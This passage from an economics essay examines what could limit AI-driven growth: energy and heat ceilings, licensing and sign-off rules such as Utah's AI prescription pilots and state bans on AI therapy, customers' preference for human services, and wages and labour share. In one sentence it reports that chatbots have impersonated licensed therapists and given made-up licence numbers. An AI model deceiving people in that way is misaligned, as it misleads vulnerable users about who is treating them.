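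People could also keep physical jobs if the world runs out of computing power before it can automate them. Bara shows that this is possible in theory, but the two papers' numbers together make it look unlikely. Even at Bara's very high estimate of the computing needed for physical labour, replacing the world's 3.6 billion workers would take less than a ten-thousandth of the computing that *GATE*'s heat limit allows. A shortage of robot hands, motors and batteries seems a more plausible obstacle.

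### How far AI could expand the limits

AI may also increase the supply of the resources it needs. Fatih Birol, head of the IEA, says in w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* that AI is "becoming an energy maker", because demand from data centres is helping to bring about new nuclear reactors and long-lasting energy storage. AI could also help engineers find minerals, invent substitutes for them and produce more from each acre.

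In the growth formula, an expanding supply of the "fixed" factor adds directly to long-run growth:

growth = TFP growth / γ + growth in usable supply

If the usable supply of energy or land rises 2% a year, long-run growth is 2 percentage points higher than with a fixed supply. This also holds when the factor is a strong complement, because growth then equals the rate of efficiency improvement plus the growth rate of supply. The supply has to keep growing, since a single large mineral discovery raises output without permanently changing its growth rate.

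The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if companies adopted them widely. It expects the extra economic growth from AI to raise energy demand by 1% to 4% by the same year, so the two effects might roughly cancel. Both estimates assume ordinary economic growth with a boost from AI, so they are of little use for judging an economy growing 20% a year.

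Energy use per AI task has also recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, because people ran far more tasks and many of the new ones needed much more energy. An AI agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

Heat eventually limits expansion on Earth. If data centres' electricity use kept growing 17% a year, it would reach *GATE*'s ceiling in about 65 years. Raising the ceiling tenfold would add only about 15 years.

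## Rules that require human work or restrict supply

The law can require humans to do a task long after a machine could do it, and can restrict the supply of something that technology could make plentiful. These rules affect the task model in different ways.

| Rule | Example | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Only a licensed therapist may treat clients | Machines cannot take over the task |
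| Required sign-off | A doctor must approve each prescription | Each unit needs some human time |
| Staffing ratio | Every airliner needs two pilots | Each vehicle, ward or class needs a set number of people |
| Liability | A company pays for harm its AI causes | Expected damages add to the machine's cost |
| Product approval | A regulator reviews a medical device before sale | The machine arrives later and costs more to develop |
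| Limits on building | A city caps the number of new homes | An input has a fixed supply |

In the model, a legal ban on automating a task has the same effect as setting the machine's productivity at that task, ψₖᵢ, to zero, so machines never take it over, however cheap computing becomes. If the law reserved 3% of tasks for people forever and σ were below 1, Jones and Tonetti's simulation of incomplete automation would apply unchanged, and growth would eventually fall back to 0.5% a year or less.

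A rule that requires a set amount of human time is in one way stricter than a ban on machines, because it stops workers from doing the job faster. Electricians can still speed up their work when robots are banned from it, but if a doctor must spend ten minutes with each patient, only the quality of that time can improve.

Liability is less likely to create a permanent bottleneck. If an AI makes one serious error in 10,000 consultations and each error leads to $50,000 in damages, liability adds $5 to the cost of a consultation. Awards may rise with incomes, but the error rate can fall. Product approval mostly causes delay, like the construction lags in the last section, unless the regulator can handle only a fixed number of applications a year.

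Limits on building make land with permission to build a fixed factor. Suppose a city allows 1,000 new homes a year, each costs $300,000 to build, and buyers bid the price up to $500,000. The $200,000 difference goes to whoever owns the permitted land. If robots halve the construction cost and the city keeps its limit, the price stays at $500,000 and the landowners' gain rises to $350,000 per home. AI could also make permission harder to get by generating long objections that someone has to answer. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes the journalist Callum Williams, who points out that an opponent of a building project can use GPT-4 to write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes.

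### A ten-minute sign-off

Suppose a doctor earns $120 an hour and spends 30 minutes on each consultation. The doctor sees 12 patients in a six-hour day, and each consultation costs $60. AI then takes over the medical history, the diagnosis and the paperwork, but the law requires a doctor to spend ten minutes checking and signing the result. The doctor can now see 36 patients a day, and each consultation costs $20 plus perhaps $1 for computing.

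No further improvement in AI can raise the number above 36. If the change took ten years, productivity would grow almost 12% a year and then stop growing.

From then on the price follows the doctor's wage. If wages rise 2% a year, the consultation costs $60 again after about 55 years. If AI makes the rest of the economy so productive that wages rise 10% a year, this takes less than 12 years. Patients whose own pay has risen as fast are still better off than before, since they pay for ten minutes of a doctor's time instead of thirty.

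The one-time gain depends on how long the required step takes. A one-minute sign-off would allow thirty times as many consultations as before, while a 25-minute sign-off would allow only 20% more.

The law could also require checks on only some cases. If doctors spent ten minutes on a random tenth of consultations, the average would be one minute per patient. If they instead checked a fixed number of cases a year, checking would no longer limit output. A random sample of 1,000 cases measures an error rate about as precisely for ten million patients as for a hundred thousand. Checking would then be supplementary work in Restrepo's sense, because it could stay fixed while everything else grew.

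### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is testing rules that loosen in this way. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive state rules for one company's product. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health started a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin and does not handle severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages.

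| Stage | Human review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription in advance |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the timing differently, with one physician at first, daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. By the company's account, the pilot starts with more human work per prescription than an ordinary appointment might need. If every review takes the same time, routine checks in the last stage need a twentieth as much human work as those in the first.

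To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. These targets would catch common problems but could miss rare ones, because even if 500 patients had no serious events, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

An older Utah pilot suggests that human work may persist even where the law no longer requires it. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, at $4 per renewal. Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the pharmacy receives them, and the next 1,000 afterwards. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received up to September. The rest may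 include requests that patients abandoned as well as those sent to doctors. In Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, said the system had been too cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

Utah cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app might count as a medical device that needs federal approval, and that it is unclear whether federal law lets an AI prescribe.

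### State laws on AI therapy

Illinois took the opposite approach in 2025. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, only a licensed person may provide therapy. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes. They may not let it communicate with clients therapeutically, make its own therapeutic decisions, detect emotions, or produce treatment plans without their review. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

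This leaves much less room for productivity growth than the ten-minute sign-off does. If a therapist spends 15 minutes on paperwork for every 45 minutes with a client, AI that did all the paperwork could raise the number of sessions by at most a third.

Nevada passed a similar ban in 2025, and *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports restrictions in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These laws differ in strictness. Vermont prohibits AI from delivering mental health services independently, whereas Tennessee prohibits AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, so a chatbot that makes no such claim could presumably still operate there.

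### Two pilots in the cockpit

Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?* describes European rules on human oversight as "intentional bottlenecks". In aviation, one of its examples, autopilots can handle most of a flight, but the European Aviation Safety Agency halted progress towards single-pilot flights because it did not think current systems could match the safety a second pilot provides.

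A required staffing ratio costs each customer less when more customers share the workers. If two pilots together cost $500 an hour and carry 180 passengers, each passenger pays less than $3 an hour for them. Even if pilots' pay rose tenfold, each passenger would pay only about $28 an hour. A rule that every taxi must have a driver would cost far more per passenger, because one or two passengers have to cover the driver's whole wage.

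Job-protection laws can also slow automation, but they are less likely to prevent it permanently. In Spain, a firm that lays off a group of workers owes each of them 20 days' pay per year of service, or 200 days' pay for someone with ten years' service. A machine that saves a fifth of the worker's wage would recover that cost in less than three years.

### What licensing rules have cost so far

Nobody yet has good data on the cost of rules against AI, but researchers have studied rules that protect doctors from competition by nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training. Some American states let nurse practitioners work independently, while others require a doctor's involvement. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine check-up for a child by 3% to 16%. Where nurse practitioners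 had more independence, they earned more and doctors earned less. The study found no sign that the rules affected the quality or safety of care. An earlier version (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2014) found that limits on prescribing reduced nurse practitioners' working hours and were associated with longer hours for doctors.

Other results are less clear. A presentation from NCSBN (2024), the association of American nursing boards, cites a 2016 study by Stange in which the right to prescribe had little effect on prices or how much care people used, and a 2020 study by Groover in which it reduced prescriptions by 8%. On quality, *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health* found that parents rated their children's health higher after states allowed independent practice.

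So the price effect is probably real but modest, and may be close to zero for some rules. It is a poor guide to the loss from excluding AI, because a nurse practitioner earns a professional's salary, while an AI consultation might cost a dollar or two. A 16% price difference is also a one-off loss that does not slow growth by itself, whereas the loss from excluding AI grows every year that AI improves.

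### Whether regulated sectors take over the economy

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that AI is "already illegal for most of the economy" and will eventually be illegal for nearly all of it, because technology in general is. The Gradient quotes this approvingly and lists four current bottlenecks: housing, energy, transport and health care, which make up more than a third of American GDP.

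Baumol's argument also applies when law, rather than the nature of the work, keeps productivity from growing. Suppose rules freeze productivity in a third of the economy, productivity elsewhere grows 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two parts is 0.5. The frozen part's share of spending rises to 56% after twenty years and 84% after fifty. Over those fifty years, overall growth falls from 6.7% a year to 1.6%.

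"Illegal" is an exaggeration, however. The law restricts only particular steps in these sectors, and hospitals and builders can use AI for much of their work. Rising prices also don't show that regulation is to blame. In Duernecker and colleagues' figures, productivity fell 0.5% a year in restaurants, which don't need licensed cooks, and rose slightly in hospitals. Agglomerations' *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites a study by Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok, who found that federal regulation alone could not explain why American business has become less dynamic.

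### The case for keeping people involved

A rule that reduces output may still be worth having. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told Perrone that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months, so an old prescription may no longer be appropriate. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding. Some other medicines on the list require blood tests, and researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found no evidence in the public documents that the system has access to the results.

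The same researchers, whose article Nonalgorithmic summarises, also worry about accountability. When a doctor makes a mistake, the patient can complain about a named person with a licence and an insurer. With Doctronic, responsibility is spread among the developer, a contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient, and the terms of service cap damages. In therapy, deception is a further problem. The Consumer Federation of America says that chatbots have impersonated licensed therapists and given made-up licence numbers.

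Accountability doesn't necessarily require human labour. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by its AI's output, so an injured patient can sue the company.

The safety case for the sign-off depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the earlier example, the sign-off costs $20. If the AI makes one serious error in 1,000 consultations, each error does $50,000 of harm, and the doctor catches half of the errors, the sign-off prevents an average of $25 of harm per consultation and is worth having. If the AI improves to one error in 10,000, the sign-off prevents only $2.50 of harm. Doctors may also become less attentive when they almost never find a mistake. A fixed minimum of human time is therefore hard to justify forever on safety grounds, although it may take a lot of experience to establish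 that serious errors are that rare.

### How long such rules could last

As legally required human work takes up a larger share of the economy's costs, the gain from abolishing the requirement grows. If AI could do the required tasks at almost no cost, the earlier formula for infinitely productive machines would give the size of the gain, again assuming that the displaced workers stay idle.

| Required work's share of all costs | Gain in output, σ = 0.3 | Gain in output, σ = 0.5 |
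|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 35% | 100% |
| 80% | 99% | 400% |

The incomes that depend on the rule grow too, because most of what customers spend on required work goes to the people who do it. The economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake often defeat a public whose losses are larger in total but thinly spread. How hard workers resist abolishing the rule also depends on what they could earn elsewhere. If anyone can train for the required work, its pay stays close to that of other jobs, and workers would lose little beyond the trouble of changing jobs. If licensing also limits entry, it raises their pay, and they would lose that extra income. If the required tasks are nearly the only human work left, they may be unable to find other jobs.

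In the table's most extreme case, the government could pay all the displaced workers their former incomes with about a sixth of the new, larger output. But the workers would have to trust future governments to keep paying, which is a good reason to refuse even a generous offer.

Professions have won some of these disputes and lost others. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reports that mental health professionals in the state had pushed for regulation. In Utah, 11 of the medical board's 14 members asked for the suspension of the Doctronic pilot in April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) shows that the state refused the next day because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. By 2025, 28 states had given nurse practitioners full authority to practise, according to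 WashU (2025). Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank, attributes resistance to medical AI mainly to health workers' economic fears. Smith could still be right about blood thinners even if Meier is right about those motives.

People can also get around a rule without repealing it. Illinois exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so a company may be able to sell much the same chatbot by describing it differently. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) notes that people already use AI for therapy, tax, legal and financial help. Self-service works best for advice. A chatbot can tell someone which drug to take, but a pharmacy still needs a valid prescription to dispense it.

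Work that people can do online is the easiest to move to another jurisdiction. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI in health care, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licences for AI medical services. Local services are better protected because customers cannot import them from elsewhere. Williams notes that London Underground drivers earn close to twice the national median, although technology that could at least partly replace them has existed for decades.

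Legal minimums could hold down world growth only if nearly every country kept them. Suppose countries with 1% of world output abolished theirs and grew 20% a year, while the rest grew 2%. After about 28 years, the small group would produce as much as all the others combined. This assumes that no other bottleneck stops them from growing so fast, and that the other countries do not change their own rules in response.

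## Services in which customers want a person

Some work may stay human without any law to protect it, because customers want a person to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls this part of the economy the "relational sector". Imas includes artists and craftspeople, but also teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, clergy and hospitality staff.

A family might pay for a human maths tutor for any of four reasons, even when an AI tutor costs almost nothing. The AI may teach less well. The parents may not trust it with their child or their child's data. The child may do the homework only to avoid disappointing a particular person. Or the parents may like being able to afford something that most families cannot. Today's spending figures don't distinguish between these reasons, but better AI will affect each of them differently.

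| Why the customer wants a person | What could change it | Likely course |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the job worse | Better AI | Fades as AI improves |
| The customer trusts a person more | A good safety record, privacy, liability | Fades with good experience, may return after a scandal |
| The relationship or the human achievement is the product | Only a change in tastes | Could last indefinitely |
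| Human time is scarce, so having it confers status | Other scarce things to show off | The wish for status lasts, but may move to other goods |

Experiments can partly separate these motives. If people compare two products without knowing who made them, their choices reflect quality alone. If only the label changes, any difference in their choices comes from trust, attachment or status.

### What buyers pay for human-made work

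In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) created a small market in computer games, with 1,025 participants across three studies. People designed games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent up to three times, testing the game in between. For comparison, another AI sent the same agent a single instruction and could not test the result. Buyers then said how much they would pay to play each game for a minute instead of the plain version it was based on, and their answers affected what they paid.

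In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those made by people. The AI's games also did better than those of 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, though by a smaller margin (0.16 standard deviations).

Only some of the buyers knew who had designed each game. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who did not know and 6.0 cents among those who did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also made no difference whether buyers thought their money would go to the human designer. But the reported p-value of 0.79 implies that the 0.8-cent difference between informed and uninformed buyers has a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, so the data cannot rule out a preference for human design almost large enough to cancel the AI's lead.

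An AI wrote the code for every game, so the experiment tested whether buyers wanted a human designer, not whether they wanted a product made without machines. Buyers also played a stranger's game for just a minute, so their attachment to its maker was probably weak.

Music listeners seem to care more. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, describe a 2024 experiment with pop and electronic dance songs. Listeners liked the AI-generated songs better on average, but they were less keen to hear a song again, and would pay less for it, when told it was AI-generated. Pop listeners accounted for most of the drop. In another experiment, which used only dance music, the label made no difference to how people rated the songs. The difference may be that pop fans care more about the singer.

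People's stated opinions of AI-made work can differ from what they will pay for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Readers rated the story lower when they thought an AI had written it, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work as much to finish it. In the survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but surveys like this probably overstate the premium. The game designers were also overconfident. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs expected to beat it by 9 cents and professionals by 17 cents.

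The evidence on status is more favourable to human work. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints and varied how many copies existed. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but an AI-generated print by only 21%. Imas attributes the difference to people regarding anything an AI helped to make as easy to reproduce, whatever the seller promises.

Scarcity can also raise a product's price when its appeal doesn't depend on human involvement. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical product after learning that some other people, chosen at random, could not have it.

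For customer service, Imas's main example is Starbucks. The company automated more of its coffee-making, decided that this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay. Because these changes came together, and better seats do not require human labour, the case does not show how much the baristas themselves mattered.

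### Emotional support, therapy and medicine

Comforting someone in distress seems the service most likely to depend on a human connection. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports three experiments in which a total of 543 people imagined situations such as the death of a parent and chose whether to receive a sympathetic message from a human or an AI. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, even though they rated the AI's messages as more empathetic.

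The AI's advantage was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when student research assistants wrote the human messages. It fell to about 0.2 points when the researchers used human messages selected for quality, some of them written by trained crisis responders.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found the opposite preference. In their first three studies, which had 1,951 participants, 63% to 76% chose to discuss their own emotional experience with an AI instead of a person. They suggest that a conversation makes people worry more about being judged than a single message does. The person they could choose was also a stranger. When a later study asked about talking to "a human", which could include a friend or a therapist, more people preferred the human.

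In two of the studies, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or a person, regardless of which they had chosen. Among people who had asked for an AI, those who got one rated the conversation much higher than those who got a person. Among people who had asked for a person, the AI clearly rated higher only on satisfaction. The AI's replies to both groups scored as equally empathetic on an automated check, so the difference seems to lie in how people received them. This is a reason for caution about the high ratings in Wenger and colleagues' experiments, where everyone got the source they had chosen.

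Labels also affect how heard people feel. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which AI responses generally made people feel better supported than human ones did. When the researchers labelled both kinds correctly, people felt equally heard by either, because the AI label reduced that feeling by roughly as much as the AI's better wording increased it.

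Some of the preference for human therapists comes from trust. In surveys of students and a national sample, *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) found that people who expected emotional support from a therapist were more likely to intend to see one. Students who worried that AI would not protect their privacy also tended to prefer human therapists. A credible privacy guarantee might remove that worry without making the AI any more like a person.

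Some people prefer a machine because it is not a person. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026) surveyed users of Ash, an AI therapy app. Of 258 users who had also seen a human therapist, 67% rated Ash as more helpful. People who are happy with their therapist have little reason to download such an app, so this is weak evidence about patients in general. But users for whom shame or stigma was a barrier to therapy rated Ash 0.75 points higher on a five-point scale than other users did.

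The medical evidence is mostly about quality. Wenger and colleagues describe a study of 585 health questions posted on Reddit. Medical professionals who did not know whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer preferred the AI's in 78.6% of cases and judged them more empathetic. The judges were not the patients, and the doctors were answering strangers online, so the study does not show whether patients would give up a doctor they know.

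The experiments on emotional support have the same gap. They compare an AI with a stranger, usually for a few minutes, but the value of a relationship with a therapist or teacher may take months to develop.

### Whether the preference fades with experience

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, a five-minute conversation with a human stranger made people much more willing to choose a human next time, while one with an AI barely changed the overall preference. The share who would choose an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5% among those who talked to a person, and rose from about 68% to 70.1% among those who talked to an AI. The results are therefore weak evidence that contact with AI reduces the preference for people. The starting shares are inferred from the group sizes in the paper, and the comparison is rough because the questions before and after were worded slightly differently.

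In a longer study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who discussed personal matters came to prefer AI more and people less for such conversations. The study had no comparison group that talked daily to a person, so it is unclear whether that would have shifted preferences towards people, as the short experiments suggest.

If people come to prefer what they are used to, price and availability will strongly affect whether they prefer an AI or a person. An AI is available at any hour and costs almost nothing, so people may turn to it first and get used to it, even if they would have liked a person equally well.

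The preference for human work could also grow stronger. A Scientific American article about experiments on AI art reports that people had no strong automatic tendency to see human or AI art as better, and concludes that they learn moral resistance to AI art over time. A learned preference can spread as well as fade, and four weeks is too short to show what happens over decades.

### Whether computing can replace the human touch

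Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work, even work that depends on empathy. He asks whether a patient would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly, never tired and was always available. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Restrepo thinks enough computing can make up for whatever a machine lacks. In the model, a missing human touch raises the computing needed to replace an hour of work to a higher but still finite amount, which may be too expensive to make automation worthwhile.

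Thompson and colleagues doubt that this applies to sport, where human struggle and achievement are part of what spectators value. Chess supports their view. Computers have played it better than people for decades, yet people spend more on watching humans play, as the economist Philip Trammell points out in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026).

The disagreement is partly about what the customer is buying. Someone who wants relief from anxiety may accept anything that provides it, and more computing could provide it better. But a spectator who wants to see how fast a human can run gets nothing from a faster machine, so in the task model a machine's productivity at being a human sprinter is zero by definition. Many services combine both kinds of demand. A nurse, for example, gives injections, which a machine might do better, and also keeps a frightened patient company.

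The experiments fit Restrepo's view quite well for short, anonymous exchanges. They do not test services such as sport, where the person's identity is the main attraction. Restrepo also accepts that hospitality, live performance and entertainment may remain human work, because they could be costly to replicate and growth may not depend on them.

### When a human service limits growth

Restrepo formally defines work as a bottleneck if total output can grow without limit only if the amount of that work or its marginal product does too. The marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of work, and it determines the price of that work in a competitive market. Restrepo calls all other work supplementary.

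Restrepo suggests that bottlenecks might include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science, while supplementary work might include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and academic economics. He stresses that the boundary between the two depends on what people in the future want.

In each of two hypothetical economies, machines produce all ordinary goods, and the quantity of these goods grows 10% a year. People provide a single service in a fixed quantity, and this service initially receives 10% of spending.

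In one economy the service is personal care, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between care and goods is 0.5, so extra goods are a poor replacement for care. In the other, the service is hotel reception. Guests will give up a certain amount of goods to have a person check them in, but they switch to a machine if a person costs more than that.

| Year | Price of care in goods (start = 1) | Care's share of spending | Growth with care | Receptionists' share of spending | Growth with receptionists |
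|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| 25 | 117 | 55% | 4.5% | 1% | 9.9% |
| 50 | 13,800 | 93% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 10% |

Care is a bottleneck, so its share of spending approaches 100% and total output can rise at most tenfold, however many goods machines make. Guests still like receptionists, who still have work, but their service is supplementary, so its share of spending approaches zero and growth in total output approaches 10% a year.

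A preference for people therefore limits growth only if more of everything else cannot make up for the fixed supply of human service. Thompson and colleagues similarly argue that even if AI can never replace athletes, the economy can keep growing through other tasks, provided that the value of an additional athlete stays bounded.

Between these two cases, a service can keep getting more expensive without holding back the economy. If σ between care and goods were 2, the price of care would rise elevenfold in fifty years, but its share of spending would fall to 1% and growth would be 9.9%. Care would still be a bottleneck under Restrepo's definition because its price has no upper limit, so a bottleneck in this sense does not necessarily restrain growth.

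### What would make human service dominate spending

If the supply of a human service is fixed, its share of spending rises only when its price rises faster than total spending on everything else. This does not require people to value human service very highly. The Forethought essay illustrates this with a consumer whose satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. Yet if L stays at 1, human services receive 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. The consumer eventually has so many goods that another doubling is worth less than a single concert ticket.

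The essay's author doubts the main assumption, that people run out of things to want from machines. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented products such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today as rivals introduced new drinks. Advanced AI could invent new products much faster.

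Time is another obstacle, because customers benefit from a performer or guide being human only if they spend time with that person. In a second example in the essay, a person divides the day between human services and machine entertainment. Once an hour of machine entertainment is more enjoyable than an hour of human services, the person gives up human services entirely, even if they are free. This result depends on the tenth hour of machine entertainment being as enjoyable as the first. If people tire of it, they will still want some human services, but perhaps only for a small part of the day.

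Human services would also have to compete for spending with other scarce things, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and uncrowded roads. Rich people who want status can buy sports teams or compete over who owns the most capital, and neither requires much labour.

Imas is more optimistic about demand for services provided by people. Households in the top fifth by income already spend disproportionately on restaurant meals, entertainment and education. People also want what others cannot have, and this desire may not fade as they get richer because it depends on comparison. Imas predicts that human service will remain a substantial part of the economy, but not that it will take over.

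In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell replied that rich people have since the Dark Ages spent more on human services than poor people have, yet societies hundreds of times richer still spend almost nothing on human performers. What the rich buy today shows how people spend extra money among existing products, but not how they would spend it once AI has invented new ones.

Imas and Trammell also disagree about which services to count. Imas notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. But many of these people have jobs because machines cannot yet do the work, so the figure does not measure how much customers want a person to do it. Trammell counts only arts, entertainment and recreation, which make up 1.1% of American GDP. Wages in that category are less than 0.6% of GDP. Spending on it would have to rise about ninetyfold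 relative to all other spending to reach half of GDP.

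## Employment, wages and the labour share

Even if machines did 95% of all tasks, almost everyone could still have a job. The same workforce would do the remaining 5%, so each of those tasks would have twenty times as many workers as if people did everything. Their wages would depend on how scarce their work was. An extra hour of human work would be very valuable if machines produced plenty of everything else but could not do the remaining tasks. If machines could do those tasks too, no employer would pay a person more than the machine cost.

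### The labour share in the task model

In Aghion and colleagues' simplest model, where one machine does as much of a task as one worker, each automated task gets K/β machines and each human task gets L/(1−β) workers. A task's cost share is proportional to its output raised to the power (σ−1)/σ, so adding up the tasks on each side gives

capital share / labour share = (β/(1−β))^(1/σ) / (K/L)^((1−σ)/σ)

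With σ below 1, more automation raises capital's share and more machines lower it. The table uses σ = 0.5.

| | Tasks done by machines | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 2 | 2.67 | 67% | 1.78 |
| Machines double | 1/2 | 4 | 3.20 | 80% | 2.56 |
| Machines take over more tasks | 2/3 | 4 | 4.50 | 50% | 2.25 |
| Machines double again | 2/3 | 8 | 6.00 | 67% | 4.00 |

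In the third row, output rises by 41%, but the wage falls by 12% because firms have spread the same machines over more tasks and workers have lost some of the work that made them scarce. Once firms build more machines, the wage rises well above its earlier level. Automation can therefore lower wages for a while and raise them in the long run, if investment keeps up and people still do some essential tasks.

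### Who gets the income in each ending

In Aghion and colleagues' simulation of steady automation, capital's share starts at zero and levels off at about one third. At σ = 0.5, the long-run figure is

capital share = (growth rate + yearly wear on capital) / investment rate

With 2% growth, 5% depreciation and 21% of output going to investment, capital's share of income is (2 + 5)/21, or one third. Automating twice as fast would raise growth to 4% and capital's share to 43%. At eight times the original pace, capital would receive all income. A higher investment rate helps workers because machines become more plentiful relative to people. If the economy invested 28% of output and still grew 2% a year, capital's share would be a quarter.

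Jones and Tonetti get a similar split when the fraction of tasks done by humans approaches zero but never reaches it. Capital's share settles at 1/(µ(1−σ)), where µ measures how steeply machines' abilities fall towards the hardest tasks. Their fit to American data implies a µ of about 3.9 and a capital share of 36%. If µ were 2, capital's share would be 71%.

The value of µ was chosen to match the past as well as possible. Between 1950 and 2000, the share of tasks done by machines rose from a third to 72%, yet labour's share of income rose slightly, from 65% to 67%. By 2023 labour's share had fallen to 58%. The simulated share stays close to 64%, so the model does not explain this recent fall, which may or may not continue.

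| Ending | Fraction of tasks done by people | Long-run labour share | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady automation (Aghion and colleagues) | Shrinks towards zero | About 67% | 2% a year |
| Incomplete automation (Jones and Tonetti) | Stops at 3% | 100% | 0.5% a year or less |
| Near-complete automation (Jones and Tonetti) | Shrinks towards zero | About 64% | 19% a year |
| Full automation (Jones and Tonetti) | Reaches zero | 0% | As fast as people improve |

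Labour's share of income is highest when automation is incomplete, but growth is also slowest. Machines make everything else so cheap that nearly all spending eventually goes to the 3% of tasks that only people can do. Labour's share rises from 63% to 100%, so the average wage rises about 27-fold while income per person rises about 17-fold. But because growth almost stops, workers eventually earn far less than in the scenario where the economy grows 19% a year and they receive 64% of income.

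The last row follows from Jones and Tonetti's equations, though they don't calculate wages. When machines can do every task, a worker can charge no more than the cost of the machine time needed to do the same job. As machines improve, each hour of machine time costs more, but replacing a worker takes fewer hours. The two effects cancel, so wages rise only if workers get better at their tasks.

### What a wage buys

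Suppose wages rise 5% a year relative to the cost of machine work. After fifty years, an hour's pay buys very different amounts of three products.

| An hour's pay buys | At the start | After 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods made entirely by machines | 1 unit | 11.5 units | No limit |
| Goods for which half the initial cost is human work | 1 unit | 1.8 units | At most 2 units |
| One-to-one service from someone with the same pay | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |

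The last row does not depend on the growth rate or on σ. If a nanny earns as much as a parent, eight hours of the nanny's time cost eight hours of the parent's pay, however rich the country becomes. A parent who pays 30% of earnings in tax can buy only 42 minutes of care with an hour's work.

Families can get more care for their money by sharing a worker. If one nursery worker looks after four children, an hour's pay buys four hours of care, before rent and other costs. With an hour's pay, someone on twice the average wage can buy two hours of an average worker's time, and someone who also has income from capital can buy more. But the total hours of work bought can't exceed the hours people work, so if some households buy more than they provide, others must buy less than they provide.

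### Wages when AI can do everything

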